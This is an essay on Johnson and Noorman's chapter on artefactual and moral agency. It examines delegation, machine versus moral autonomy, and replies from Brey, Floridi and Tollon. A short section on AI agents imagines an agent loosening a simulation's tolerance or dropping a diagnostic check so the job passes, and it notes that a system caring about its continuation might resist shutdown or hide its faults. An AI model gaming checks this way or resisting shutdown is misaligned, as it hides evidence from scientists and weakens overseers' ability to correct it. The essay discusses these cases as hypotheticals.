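# Deborah G. Johnson and Merel Noorman's "Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency"

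## The chapter, its question and its view of artefacts

*Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency* (2014) is a chapter in the philosophy of technology by Deborah G. Johnson and Merel Noorman. It appeared in Peter Kroes and Peter-Paul Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, a collection on whether it makes sense to call artefacts, the things people make, morally good or bad. Johnson and Noorman address one part of that question, which is whether an artefact, such as a traffic light or a computer program, can be an agent, and whether it can be a moral agent. An agent, in the broadest sense, is anything that can act in the world. A moral agent, in the traditional sense, is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible. Several writers in this debate use "moral agent" for something weaker, and much of the disagreement depends on which sense they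 mean.

Johnson, an emeritus professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia, published one of the first computer ethics textbooks in 1985, according to the Great Transition Initiative's page *Deborah G. Johnson*. According to the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' page *Merel Noorman*, Noorman is now associate professor of Responsible AI there and has a background in artificial intelligence and in science and technology studies (STS, the study of how science, technology and society shape one another).

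Johnson and Noorman accept that people can sensibly call an artefact a moral agent if they mean only that it makes a difference to morally important outcomes, or that it performs a morally important task which humans have delegated to it. Neither use makes the artefact responsible for anything or gives it moral standing, the position of a being that can hold rights and bear responsibility. They find a third use "problematic", in which people liken some feature of a machine to human moral autonomy and then grant the machine the status that goes with that autonomy.

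The contributors to the volume disagree about the moral role of artefacts. In their introduction, Kroes and Verbeek set out the traditional view, on which only agents and their acts are open to moral judgement. On that view it is a category mistake to call a speed bump or a gun good, bad or even neutral. Among the contributors, Joseph Pitt comes closest to this view. He defends value neutrality, the thesis that artefacts contain no values, because so many values enter into the human decisions behind an artefact that nobody can pick out one as the artefact's own. Ibo van de Poel and Kroes reply that a design can embody values. Philip Brey will not call artefacts agents but gives them moral roles, and Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers examine how artefacts change which actions are open to a person and how appealing each one is. Lucas Introna, Allan Hanson and Verbeek all locate agency in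 humans and things together. Luciano Floridi argues that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Johnson and Noorman's position on responsibility is close to Brey's, though unlike him they are willing to keep the word "agent".

### Johnson's earlier position

Eight years before, Johnson had been less willing. In *Computer Systems* (2006), Johnson defended the view that computers are "moral entities" but not, on their own, moral agents. She thought the debate had trapped its participants into a bad choice, in which computers either are moral agents or have nothing to do with morality. To find a way between the two she took a standard account from the philosophy of action and asked how far a computer satisfies it. The account has five conditions:

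1. There is an agent with an internal state. The state consists of beliefs, desires and other mental states, and one of these must be an intending to act.
2. There is an outward, embodied event: the agent does something, moves in some way.
3. The internal state causes the event, and the movement is rationally directed at some state of the world.
4. The outward behaviour has an outward effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, a recipient whom the action can help or harm.

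Johnson argued that computers easily meet the last four conditions. Changes inside the machine cause pixels to shift or another device to start, and the effect may reach a person, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine. But computers fail the first condition. Other writers had concentrated on whether a computer's states could count as mental states. Johnson focused on the intending to act, because she thought that was where freedom comes in. Suppose John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach. John picks his up and pulls the trigger; Jack does not. The difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. Johnson held that moral responsibility makes no sense without such freedom, just as it makes no sense for a sneeze.

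An obvious objection is that some programs are not deterministic either. Neural networks learn to behave in ways their programmers cannot follow, so perhaps they too have something like freedom. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the morally relevant respect, and she admits that human freedom is itself "somewhat mysterious". Her argument is weak here. If nobody can tell whether the two kinds of freedom are alike, it seems that nobody can tell whether a computer could meet the first condition, yet she concludes that computers are not, and never can be, independent moral agents.

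Johnson also has an argument that does not depend on what freedom is. She says that computers have intentionality, by which philosophers mean directedness at something. An artefact has intentionality in that it is poised to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. A search engine turns typed words into a page of results because somebody built it to do so. A stick also turns a push into a movement, but nobody designed the stick. Whenever a computer system does something, Johnson finds a triad of intentionality at work: that of the designer who poised the system to behave as it does, that of the system, and that of the user who sets it going. The three differ in kind, since only the designer and user have mental states, but all three belong in a moral assessment of what happened.

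Johnson's plainest example is a landmine. Soldiers bury it during a battle, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. No one was controlling the mine when it went off, and neither its designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was in that field and why a footstep set it off. Johnson then applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each, and learns as it goes which method of entry works best. After a while, neither designer nor user may know exactly how it works. In her view, this doesn't change the relationship between the program and the people behind it; it only means that they took a risk by starting something whose consequences they could not foresee. She thinks it would be "dangerous" to call such a program an independent moral agent, because doing so separates the machine's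 behaviour from the people who made and launched it, and encourages the belief that technology develops by its own logic, which nobody can alter.

Compared with this, the 2014 chapter is less of a retreat than its vocabulary suggests. Johnson had already noted in 2006 that the phrase "artificial moral agent" is a hedge that may mean either an agent comparable to a human one or merely a machine that performs a task for somebody, with moral consequences. In the later chapter, she and Noorman accept the weaker meaning and work out how far it applies. Johnson had also already called artefacts "abstractions from reality", an idea the chapter opens by developing at length.

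### The refrigerator and the line around it

People ordinarily speak of natural things, human beings and artefacts as separate kinds. Johnson and Noorman accept this as a description of how people talk, but point out that the kinds overlap, because humans are part of nature and artefacts are natural material that humans have reworked. They define an artefact as a material object made by humans, such as a fork or a computer program running on a machine. The standard philosophical definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artifacts, adds that somebody made the object intentionally, for a purpose. Johnson and Noorman keep the idea of purpose but locate it in the wider arrangement in which the object functions.

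Johnson and Noorman call that arrangement a sociotechnical system. It consists of the artefacts, people and institutions that together produce a result we usually credit to one artefact. In her entry for the same encyclopedia, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Noorman describes these as systems in which human and technological components divide the tasks and affect one another.

The chapter's main example is Johnson's own refrigerator, a chunk of plastic and metal. Some people might call it autonomous because it maintains its temperature "on its own". A thermostat detects the temperature and signals other parts to raise or lower it. One could even describe the refrigerator as an agent acting on her behalf, and it does make a difference to her life, because it keeps her food and drink from spoiling.

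But the refrigerator needs electricity to keep food cold, and that requires a socket, wires running through the house and out to the street, and a power station owned by Dominion Virginia Power. The refrigerator is therefore a component of a much larger system, as well as a technological system in its own right, made up of a motor, vents, wires and shelves.

Johnson and Noorman then add people to a picture that so far contains only things. An electrician had to lay the wire, and the power company's employees have to work each day. Johnson has to plug the refrigerator in, buy food, open and close the door, and pay her bill, or the company will cut her off. She can buy food that needs refrigeration only if grocery stores carry it, and the stores depend on trucks and aeroplanes to bring it from far away. Without enough of these people, the chunk in the kitchen no longer does what a refrigerator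 does, even though nothing in it is broken.

Johnson and Noorman answer that people have settled by convention where the refrigerator begins and ends. They count the box in the kitchen as the refrigerator and leave out the grid, the company, the trucks and the owner. Seeing an artefact as one distinct thing is a mental act that separates it from the surroundings in which it functions. People can still see the activity behind the scenes, but it then takes some effort.

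Johnson and Noorman can call this line a mental act without denying that a refrigerator has a casing and that two people can carry it out of the door. They say themselves that the usual line makes the object easier to point to, move, choose and sell. But the example shows that whatever keeps the food cold does not end at the casing. The casing is the right boundary for a question about weight or price, but if the question is who or what brought about a result, somebody has to choose the boundary, and there is no special reason to choose the casing.

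Johnson and Noorman quote Lucy Suchman, an STS scholar, who takes the boundaries between persons and machines to be "discursively rather than naturally effected", meaning that people establish them in how they talk and can always redraw them. They also take from Karen Barad the point that these boundaries have social and material consequences.

Johnson and Noorman use the automatic pilot to test the suggestion that computers differ from artefacts such as refrigerators because they are more autonomous, or autonomous in a special way. The automatic pilot is a software system that does many of the tasks human pilots used to do and still do when it is off. It can control an aeroplane only because engineers designed it to and carefully connected it to the other parts of the aircraft, though it is easy to think of it as an agent. Humans also decided when it takes over, which in most designs is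 when a pilot flips a switch. Engineers could instead let another device on board or a person at a remote location trigger the change, and they could hand over more and more of the decision to the machinery. Each design would divide the labour between people and equipment differently, but the automatic pilot would still work only as a component of a larger system.

Johnson and Noorman say it is "not obvious" whether the automatic pilot's agency differs from that of other artefacts, and the example supports no more than that. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks computation makes the difference. It could hardly show that no difference exists, because any machine, however capable, would have designers and surroundings, and so would get the same result from the test.

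### People and things on the same footing

Johnson and Noorman mention in passing that the human pilot, too, functions only as part of the larger system, so being embedded in a system does not distinguish people from artefacts. Actor-network theory, a school of sociology that began in the study of science, starts from this point. Law (1992) summarises the theory in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*. To explain how something came about, the sociologist traces everything that contributed, including people, machines, animals, texts, money and buildings. The sociologist does not assume at the outset that people do the real work and things merely serve them, or that technology drives people, but finds out in each case which matters most.

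When Law gives a lecture, for example, the overhead projector plays a part in his dealings with the students because it amplifies what he says and gives them little chance to answer back. He likewise argues that without his computer, colleagues, office and books, he would not be a sociologist who writes papers, but "something quite other". A machine is also a network that includes its operators, users and repairers, though people usually don't notice this. A television looks like one simple object until it breaks down and its owner has to deal with electronic components and the people who can mend them. The refrigerator example, with its power company and unpaid bill, is similar.

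Law writes that saying people and objects do not differ fundamentally is "an analytical stance, not an ethical position", and that it takes away none of the rights or duties we ordinarily accord to people. This leaves room for Johnson and Noorman, who share the picture of many interdependent contributors but insist on important asymmetries between humans and artefacts. The refrigerator example cannot establish their whole case, because if dependence on a network were enough to rule out moral agency, it would rule out human moral agency as well. They therefore look for the asymmetry in responsibility and autonomy.

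Johnson and Noorman keep the familiar terms "human" and "artefact", and they do not ask anyone to stop making such distinctions. They cite Introna, whose own contribution to the volume calls for a new ontology without the traditional division between human and artefact, as proof that the world can be divided in other ways. They see some use in speaking of an artefact's agency, because it can draw attention to how much artefacts shape human life, and so to the decisions people make in designing and deploying them. But they find it odd to mentally separate one piece of material from a working whole of people and things, and then ask whether that piece has agency by itself.

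## Artefacts as causes and as delegates

Johnson and Noorman accept calling a thing a "moral agent" when it makes a difference to a moral outcome, a use based on what they call causal efficacy. They also accept the term for a thing that performs a delegated task, a use based on what they call "acting for". They think problems arise when people confuse causal efficacy and "acting for" with each other or with autonomy, the ability to think, decide and intend, and to act accordingly.

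### Causal efficacy

Artefacts change what happens, whether they run by themselves, like a thermostat, or need someone to operate them, like a gun. Some of these changes matter morally. A playpen helps parents keep a child safe, and an ambulance gets treatment to a patient quickly. Aqueducts and antiseptics have helped people live longer, and landmines kill and maim the innocent. Johnson and Noorman think artefacts can even alter moral notions. The use of computers for so many activities has changed the kind and degree of privacy people have. Mobile phones and reproductive technologies have changed how family members relate to one another.

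On this basis, Johnson and Noorman say that we can "meaningfully think of artefacts as moral agents", though they add that artefacts have causal efficacy only in combination with humans. As a claim about physical causes, this is false, because an abandoned dam keeps holding back a river long after its builders have died. Johnson and Noorman are thinking of the human activity that goes unmentioned when someone says that an ambulance saved a life. The dam fits this too, in a way, because people chose its site and built it. But the dam depends only on past human activity, while the refrigerator stops working without ongoing human activity, and the chapter does not distinguish these two kinds of dependence.

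In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, a critical appraisal of the chapter, Tollon finds artefacts' causal efficacy unproblematic but writes that it "would not entail a distinctly moral type of agency". He reasons that such an artefact bears no responsibility and therefore has no distinctly moral agency. That follows in the traditional sense of "moral agent", but it doesn't contradict Johnson and Noorman, who use the weaker sense, in which an ambulance can be a moral agent without having moral standing.

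Tollon counts a hammer as a mere tool rather than a causally efficacious agent, because the task is not part of the hammer's make-up in the way that searching is part of a search engine's. Johnson and Noorman do not make this distinction. Their examples of artefacts that make a difference include guns and bicycles, so a hammer should qualify too.

### Acting for others

In law, a principal authorises an agent, such as an estate agent or a literary agent, to negotiate on the principal's behalf. Johnson and Noorman find a similar idea in the work of the French sociologist Bruno Latour, whose essay *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992) treats artefacts as replacements for human actors.

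A police officer could direct traffic at a busy crossroads with hand signals. Regulators and engineers can instead put up a traffic light and build into its design their intention that drivers should take turns. The light then does the officer's work, which Latour describes as delegating part of a "program of action" to a machine. A mechanical door groomer likewise replaces a person who would open and close the door of a building. It works on behalf of the architects and owners who installed it, and also of the people who walk through. Both artefacts have causal efficacy, but they also perform tasks that people assigned to them.

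Computer scientists use "agent" in much the same way for programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as finding relevant news or negotiating with other programs. They use the word to distinguish these programs from other software because the programs learn their users' interests and habits and use what they learn. When a delegated task has moral weight, Johnson and Noorman are willing to call the artefact a moral agent. A mobile phone that lets parents keep track of their children could count as one.

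But Johnson and Noorman insist that this way of speaking is a metaphor. People talk about a robot vacuum cleaner *as if* it were a housekeeper. They say that treating programs as if they were agents helps people understand and design them, citing Noorman's *Mind the Gap* (2009), a critique of analogies between humans and technology. The metaphor can also mislead, because it draws attention to similarities and away from differences. A person who thinks of tax software as a personal accountant may forget that the two differ in important ways. And people may believe they have explained a machine when they have only compared it to something they understand just as poorly, such as human consciousness. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on large language models, similarly objects to the phrase "agentic AI", which it says moves perceived responsibility from human institutions to machines.

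The idea that artefacts act for people is only partly metaphorical, though. The traffic light does regulate the crossing, and engineers installed it for that purpose. The metaphor is the suggestion that the light stands to the engineers as an employee stands to an employer.

Johnson and Powers had already explored the limits of that comparison in *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2009), which proposed human surrogate agency as a model for the moral agency of computers. A surrogate agent, such as a stockbroker or a lawyer, pursues a client's interests within the limits of a role. The surrogate's own interest is in fulfilling that role, which has its own moral rules. Johnson and Powers pointed out that computer programs also receive information from a user, work towards an outcome the user wants and have to stay within constraints. They also found differences. A human surrogate often has a duty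 to gather and update the information the job requires, whereas a program's information depends on how it was built and on the person it serves. A client can also sue a careless human agent. From these differences they inferred that computer agents need standards of diligence, perhaps before they go into operation, but they left open whether the agents, their designers or both should be accountable. The 2014 chapter, by contrast, gives the artefact no share of the responsibility.

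### What people hand over when they delegate

Johnson and Noorman argue that people generally delegate both tasks and responsibility to other people, but only tasks to artefacts.

Suppose a writer hires a literary agent to find a publisher for a book. The writer sets the goal and perhaps some limits, such as allowing the agent to negotiate only the preliminary terms of a contract. The agent's best moves depend on what publishers offer, so nobody can specify them all in advance. The writer therefore gives her some latitude, relying on her expertise and her understanding of what the writer wants. If circumstances change, the two can renegotiate the goal. In taking on the task, the agent also takes on responsibility for her decisions, so the writer can ask her to explain them and can praise or blame her for them.

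Johnson and Noorman allow that we might call a hospital ventilator a moral agent because its task, keeping a patient breathing, is of the greatest moral importance. If it stops, investigators may identify it as the point of failure. It is then responsible in the sense that ice is responsible for a fall, but people look for someone to blame among those who made the ventilator or put it to use. Similarly, one might call a landmine an "immoral agent" because the people who buried it gave it the task of killing or maiming whoever steps on it, but those people remain to blame for what it does.

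Johnson and Noorman use a clock to explain the difference. Drawing on work by Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, they say that people who delegate to an artefact arrange its tasks so that it behaves according to "well-defined rules and protocols". The artefact's behaviour may vary only in ways that make no difference to anyone, as when the hands of a clock are a few milliseconds fast or slow. If the hands start to run backwards, the owner says the clock is malfunctioning and blames the maker. Someone might say in fun that the clock is behaving badly, but Johnson and Noorman think a serious practice of blaming clocks would be blurry at best and probably incoherent.

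It is hard to disagree with the paper about clocks, but the clock differs from the literary agent in two ways. It follows fixed rules, which leave it no judgement to exercise, and it cannot answer for anything it does. The example therefore cannot show which difference explains why we don't hold the clock responsible.

### Brey's objection and the pothole

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, agrees with Johnson and Noorman about responsibility but explains why he will not call artefacts agents. On the standard conception, as he describes it, a moral agent can reason about right and wrong, is expected by others to behave morally, and bears responsibility. Several philosophers want to widen the concept to include artefacts, mostly for the practical reason that this makes the moral role of artefacts easier to see. Brey agrees that the concept should be judged on practical grounds,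 but he thinks a good concept should bring out something important without hiding something else important, and that the wider concept of agency hides what is special about action.

Brey defines an action as behaviour that comes from an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. If John drinks some milk, we can explain it by his fear of dehydration and his belief that milk will help. If John blinks because sand got in his eye, there is only a cause. Brey gives two reasons for keeping this distinction in the word "agent". First, people value human beings partly for their ability to form intentions and choose to act on them, and he thinks calling screwdrivers agents too damages this picture of ourselves. Second, explanations by reasons, unlike explanations by causes, tell us about a person's motives and justifications, to which we respond morally as well as physically.

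He adds that a being that can deliberate about right and wrong can be influenced differently from an artefact. A town can argue with a police officer about how to direct traffic, but it has to rebuild a speed bump to make it work differently. Brey thinks it is not enough to call both of them moral agents and remember that only the human kind deliberates and bears responsibility, because features dropped from the definition of a basic concept become less central in our thinking.

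His main target among Johnson's writings is *The Moral Agency of Technology* (2004), an unpublished workshop paper by Powers and Johnson. They held that agency requires causality and intentionality but no mind. A telephone, for instance, is directed at human fingers and ears. A speed bump is directed at cars, and the purpose its designer gave it can explain why a car slowed down. A pothole may slow the car as much, but no one designed it to do so. Powers and Johnson therefore counted the speed bump, but not the pothole, as an agent.

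Brey replies that they confuse intentional properties with intentional states. A speed bump is directed at cars because people designed it to be, which the philosopher John Searle calls derived intentionality. But the bump has no beliefs or intentions that could serve as its reasons. The car slowed down because designers and traffic controllers intended cars to slow there and used a speed bump to bring that about, so a complete explanation includes only people's intentions. I think this reply succeeds against the claim that artefacts have reasons, but it doesn't address the difference that Powers and Johnson noticed between the bump and the hole.

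Brey keeps that difference but uses his own terms. He proposes a "structural ethics" that studies networks of people and things alongside the ethics of individual conduct. He calls anything in a network that helps to determine a moral outcome, or to shape someone's moral behaviour, a "moral factor", but he assigns responsibility only to humans. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. If the outcome is safe driving, a speed bump and a traffic controller are both intentional positive factors, a pothole that slows the traffic is an accidental positive factor, and oil that someone pours on the road to cause a crash is an intentional negative one. To assess whether a surveillance camera protects privacy, an investigator would look at the software, the operators, the rules they work under and the room where they watch the images.

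If, for Johnson and Noorman, making a difference to a moral outcome is enough for weak moral agency, then a pothole that keeps a driver from hitting a child has it, and so does a patch of ice. They could reply that they are discussing only artefacts, and that nobody makes a pothole. But that reply excludes the pothole because it isn't an artefact, even though it has causal efficacy. They could instead require that somebody gave the thing its task, which would admit the speed bump and exclude the pothole, but this is the same as "acting for". It would also leave out effects that nobody delegated to an artefact, such as what mobile phones have done to family life.

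"Moral factor" is therefore the better term for causal efficacy, because it covers the same things and nobody will take it to imply responsibility. Johnson and Noorman object that reserving moral agency for autonomous beings overlooks the role of artefacts in morality, but this objection does not apply to Brey, who describes that role in detail without calling them agents. The case against "agent" is weaker when it means something that acts for someone else. The word has long been familiar in that sense from estate agents, and Brey offers no evidence that the wider use has damaged anyone's view of human beings.

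### Delegates without well-defined rules

The claim that artefacts follow well-defined rules was plausible for clocks and traffic lights but fits current AI agents badly. These agents are systems built on language models that use software tools to carry out work for a user. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), they interpret vague instructions, which gives them more discretion over how to do the task. Some of their tasks are long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise does not by itself show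 that the agents improved.

These figures measure how long tasks are, not how loosely people specify them, and OpenAI speaks of "well-defined research tasks". But a task can be well defined without well-defined rules for carrying it out. The writer's instruction to find a publisher is clear, yet it leaves the literary agent nearly everything to decide. A computer running a language model does follow exact rules at every step of its arithmetic, but Johnson and Noorman's claim concerns what the person who delegates has laid down, and nobody has laid down how the AI agent should spend those hours.

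The agent's behaviour can also vary in ways that matter to people. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines an agent asked to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but this would hide evidence the scientists need. The agent would have done what the instruction literally asked, so this is not much like a clock running backwards.

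The asymmetry of responsibility would now be open to challenge if it rested on fixed rules. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability, whether the delegate is a human or an AI. They also want AI agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a human to check it, which resembles the renegotiation that Johnson and Noorman reserve for human delegates. But the definition Tomašev and colleagues give is part of a design proposal. An organisation can record that a program is "responsible" for a job, meaning that the program has to do it, without anyone being able to blame the program when the job goes wrong.

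DeBardeleben explains the asymmetry by what a human operator and an AI agent can lose. A human operator knows that if she misuses her authority today, she may later lose it, or her career, and this affects what she does before anything has gone wrong. An AI agent has no professional standing to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. This explanation applies to an agent with wide discretion as much as to a clock, and it requires no mention of rules and no view about whether machines are conscious.

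This reason is narrower than Johnson and Noorman need, because it explains why sanctions work on people but not who deserves blame. It might also stop being true. DeBardeleben accepts that a future system could come to care about its continued operation, though giving it that concern might also give it a reason to resist shutdown or hide its faults. So the asymmetry can hold even if the claim about rules is false, but it then has to depend on the delegate's inability to answer for its decisions.

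The asymmetry does become harder to accept when an artefact no longer follows fixed rules. The literary agent has both latitude and responsibility, and the clock has neither. A coding agent has latitude, but responsibility stays with people, who may not have known about the decisions it made. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of such systems, points out that when a software agent approves something, nobody becomes responsible for the approval unless the people who set up the surrounding system have arranged for someone to be.

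## The argument against treating machine autonomy as moral autonomy

People readily call a coding agent autonomous when it can work for hours with nobody watching, but Johnson and Noorman warn that the word has two meanings. In moral philosophy, a being is autonomous if it can choose freely and act for reasons, whereas in engineering, a thing is autonomous if it runs without anyone controlling it at the time, as Johnson's refrigerator does when it keeps its temperature steady. Johnson and Noorman accept that machine learning has made programs better at running this way in unfamiliar surroundings, but they hold that operational independence "has little to do with morality".

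### From metaphor to status

Johnson and Noorman do not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Moral rules tell a being what it ought to do, and they make sense only for a being that can freely choose what to do ("ought implies can").
2. Humans have this capacity, which is moral autonomy. Because they have it, people can hold them responsible and grant them certain rights.
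3. When engineers call a machine autonomous, they mean only that it operates without immediate human control.
4. A machine can do that without being able to choose freely, so operational independence does not justify responsibility or rights.
5. Some people point to a likeness between a machine's autonomy and a human's, and conclude that the machine has, or will one day have, the moral status that goes with human autonomy. But the likeness is a metaphor, and it cannot show that the machine has the capacity on which the status depends.
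6. Such a likeness is therefore no basis for treating a machine as a moral agent in the traditional sense.

This argument works well against the inference it describes. The refrigerator shows that a thing can run by itself without choosing anything, and giving it more tasks or more hours does not obviously change that. But someone with independent evidence that a machine could choose freely would not make this mistake. The six steps do not support Johnson and Noorman's broader claim that the suggestion of morally autonomous machines "seems misconceived".

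"Ought implies can" is not enough to establish Johnson and Noorman's claim that morality requires free choice. Philosophers usually take the principle to mean that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Someone who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, but a rescue robot that can swim would pass this test. Johnson and Noorman need the stronger idea they take from Kant, who distinguished things that behave according to natural law from beings that behave according to their conception of a law. A stone falls because of gravity, whereas a driver stops at a red light because she knows the rule, and she could have driven on. The argument therefore depends heavily on what it means to say that she could have driven on.

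The claim that moral autonomy is the basis of rights is weaker than the claim about responsibility. If a bear steals food from campers, nobody blames it, but it would still be wrong to torture the bear for fun. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use this example to distinguish moral agents from moral patients, the beings to whom others have duties. They suggest that being a moral patient depends on consciousness. If they are right, a machine without consciousness might one day be a limited sort of moral agent without being a moral patient.

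Legal rights are even easier to separate from moral autonomy. Johnson and Noorman include owning property among the rights that depend on a being's status, but corporations own property. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. He thinks it unlikely that any AI system is an individual moral agent, because the threshold is so high. But he would consider legal agency for a very capable system if nobody could adequately trace its behaviour to a particular human decision. Its developers and owners would still be responsible as well. Johnson and Noorman treat status more or less as a package, so a machine either remains an instrument or approaches the standing of a person. Fourie's scheme allows something in between, which their argument doesn't rule out.

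### Complementary roles and changing status

Johnson and Noorman also keep the two kinds of status apart because humans and artefacts now complement each other. People may treat an artefact merely as a means. They don't expect it to make judgements from its own motives or desires, or to account for its decisions, and they set the limits within which it operates. An artefact with a moral status comparable to a human's would no longer fit this arrangement. Johnson and Noorman are concerned about artefacts gaining such a status, as well as about Brey's worry that sharing the word "agent" with artefacts might diminish the moral image of humans.

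This is a reason not to want morally autonomous machines, and perhaps not to build them, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular machine is morally autonomous. If a machine could choose freely, its convenience as an instrument would be a poor reason to deny that it was morally autonomous.

Johnson and Noorman also concede that the status of things and humans is "not immutable". Actor-network theory treats the categories of natural, human and artefactual as the outcome of negotiation, and Suchman describes the difference in status between humans and machines as a product of history and culture. But Johnson and Noorman warn that a change in status would affect how people ascribe responsibility and rights.

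This is hard to reconcile with the claim that status rests on a capacity. If people settle status by negotiation, a society that began to blame its machines would seem to have made no mistake. Johnson and Noorman could answer that people confer the status, but that the capacity to choose gives them a good reason to confer it on some beings and not others. They need an answer like this but do not give one. In *Artificial Systems* (2023), Tollon goes further towards the social view. He argues that people ascribe agency, and that when they do, they are asking whether the agent is responsible for its actions. He therefore also needs to explain when the ascription is right.

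### Floridi's morality without minds

Floridi tries to avoid the question of free choice. *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature* (2014), his chapter in the same volume, begins with the idea that whether something counts as an agent depends on which of its features an observer considers. He imagines three people talking about an object. Anne, a collector, notes that it has had only one owner. Ben, a tinkerer, says that the engine isn't original, and Carole, an economist, complains that spare parts are expensive. They are probably discussing a car, but each describes it at a different "level of abstraction", which Floridi defines as a finite set of observable features.

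At the level he recommends, an agent has to meet three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without this being a direct response to something outside it.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi then defines an action as morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and a moral agent as any agent capable of such actions. Suppose H and W each look after hospital patients. Both record a patient's condition, make flexible decisions about room temperature, and revise their procedures after treatments succeed or fail. H kills one patient and W cures another. One is human and the other artificial, but an observer at this level can't tell which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents.

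He considers the objection that an artificial agent is not free, and answers that such agents are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. But this assumes that they choose. Johnson and Noorman say that an artefact's behaviour results from causes, "be it deterministic or non-deterministic", and it is hard to see how adding chance to a mechanism would turn its output into a choice.

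Floridi takes the objection about responsibility more seriously. He grants that it would be "ridiculous to praise or blame" an artificial agent, but he distinguishes responsibility from accountability. An agent is accountable for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother, so Floridi considers him accountable but not responsible. Likewise, a search-and-rescue dog may save a life while merely playing a game. If an artificial agent does harm, people can modify, isolate or delete it without thinking it guilty, much as antivirus software deals with an infected file.

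One of Floridi's own examples shows how little follows from being an agent in his sense. Menace is a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random to make a move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played. After a draw the operator doubles them, and after a win quadruples them. Eventually Menace never loses. Someone who watches only the results of many games sees Menace change how it plays, so at that level it is an agent. But someone who can also see inside the boxes finds a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

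Floridi says that the same holds for software that learns. Users who cannot see the code may be dealing with an agent, while those who can read it are not. A company could then end its program's moral agency by publishing the code, without changing how the program behaves. Floridi denies that all levels of abstraction are equally good, because people can compare them by, for example, how well they explain a system. That is a sensible way to choose a description, but a being's moral standing should not depend on who has read its code.

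### The reply from Johnson and Miller

Johnson and Noorman do not discuss Floridi in their chapter, but Johnson had already answered the 2004 article by Floridi and Jeff Sanders on which Floridi's chapter draws. As Tollon reports, Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, deny that performing the same task makes two things, such as a traffic light and a police officer, morally the same.

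Johnson and Miller support this by distinguishing two kinds of model. Scientists test a scientific model against the world, and it is good if it accurately represents what happens there. An operational model only has to produce the desired result. Tollon illustrates this with a trading program, which has to make as much money as possible within certain constraints and need not think like a human trader. Similar results are therefore poor evidence of a similar process. Johnson and Miller conclude that calling such systems moral agents would reduce morality to functionality.

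Their reply works against anyone who infers from the hospital example that the artificial carer deserves blame, but Floridi does not infer this. It also leaves open what to say about a machine built as a scientific model of human decision-making. Johnson and Noorman discuss the idea that human autonomy might consist of computations that a computer could reproduce, and answer that this would produce "only a simulation" of moral autonomy. But if human autonomy did consist of computations, a machine that carried them out might really have autonomy, just as a calculator really adds. They would need to show that autonomy differs from addition in this respect.

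Much of the dispute with Floridi is about words. An email filter that learns its user's preferences may sometimes delete an important message. Floridi and Johnson agree that such a filter can do harm without having a mind, and that blaming it would be silly. Johnson and Noorman could also call it a moral agent in their weak, causal sense of the term. That sense is broader than Floridi's, because it includes an ordinary thermostat, which makes a difference to people's lives but lacks the adaptability Floridi requires. Johnson and Noorman also don't contradict him when they say that nobody expects artefacts to account for their decisions. They mean that nobody expects artefacts to explain them, whereas Floridi calls a system accountable merely because it is the source of something good or bad.

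Floridi welcomes the possibility that people could stop looking for a responsible individual once they have found an artificial source of the harm. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, argue that even if a system can learn and meets the conditions Floridi and Sanders set for moral agency, its designer retains strong moral responsibility. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a machine can be accountable in Floridi's sense while its designer is to blame. But in practice, investigators who followed Floridi could stop at the machine, while those who followed Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf would also examine the designer's conduct.

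### Tollon's two objections

Tollon would rather stop using "autonomy" in this debate, in either sense.

Tollon's objection to the engineering sense of autonomy draws on Richard Alterman, who described two stages in the life of an AI system. In the "getting ready" stage, people prepare the system for its task, and in the "running" stage it does what they designed it to do. Only the running stage is supposed to be autonomous. But when the system meets an error, its developers return it to the first stage, fix the bug and start it again. As this cycle repeats, the system's intelligence comes to depend on both stages, and Alterman credits it mostly to "a joint person–machine practice". Tollon concludes that nobody can say where autonomy begins, and that the word does not describe how people develop such systems. He allows that it may still be useful for describing the systems' behaviour.

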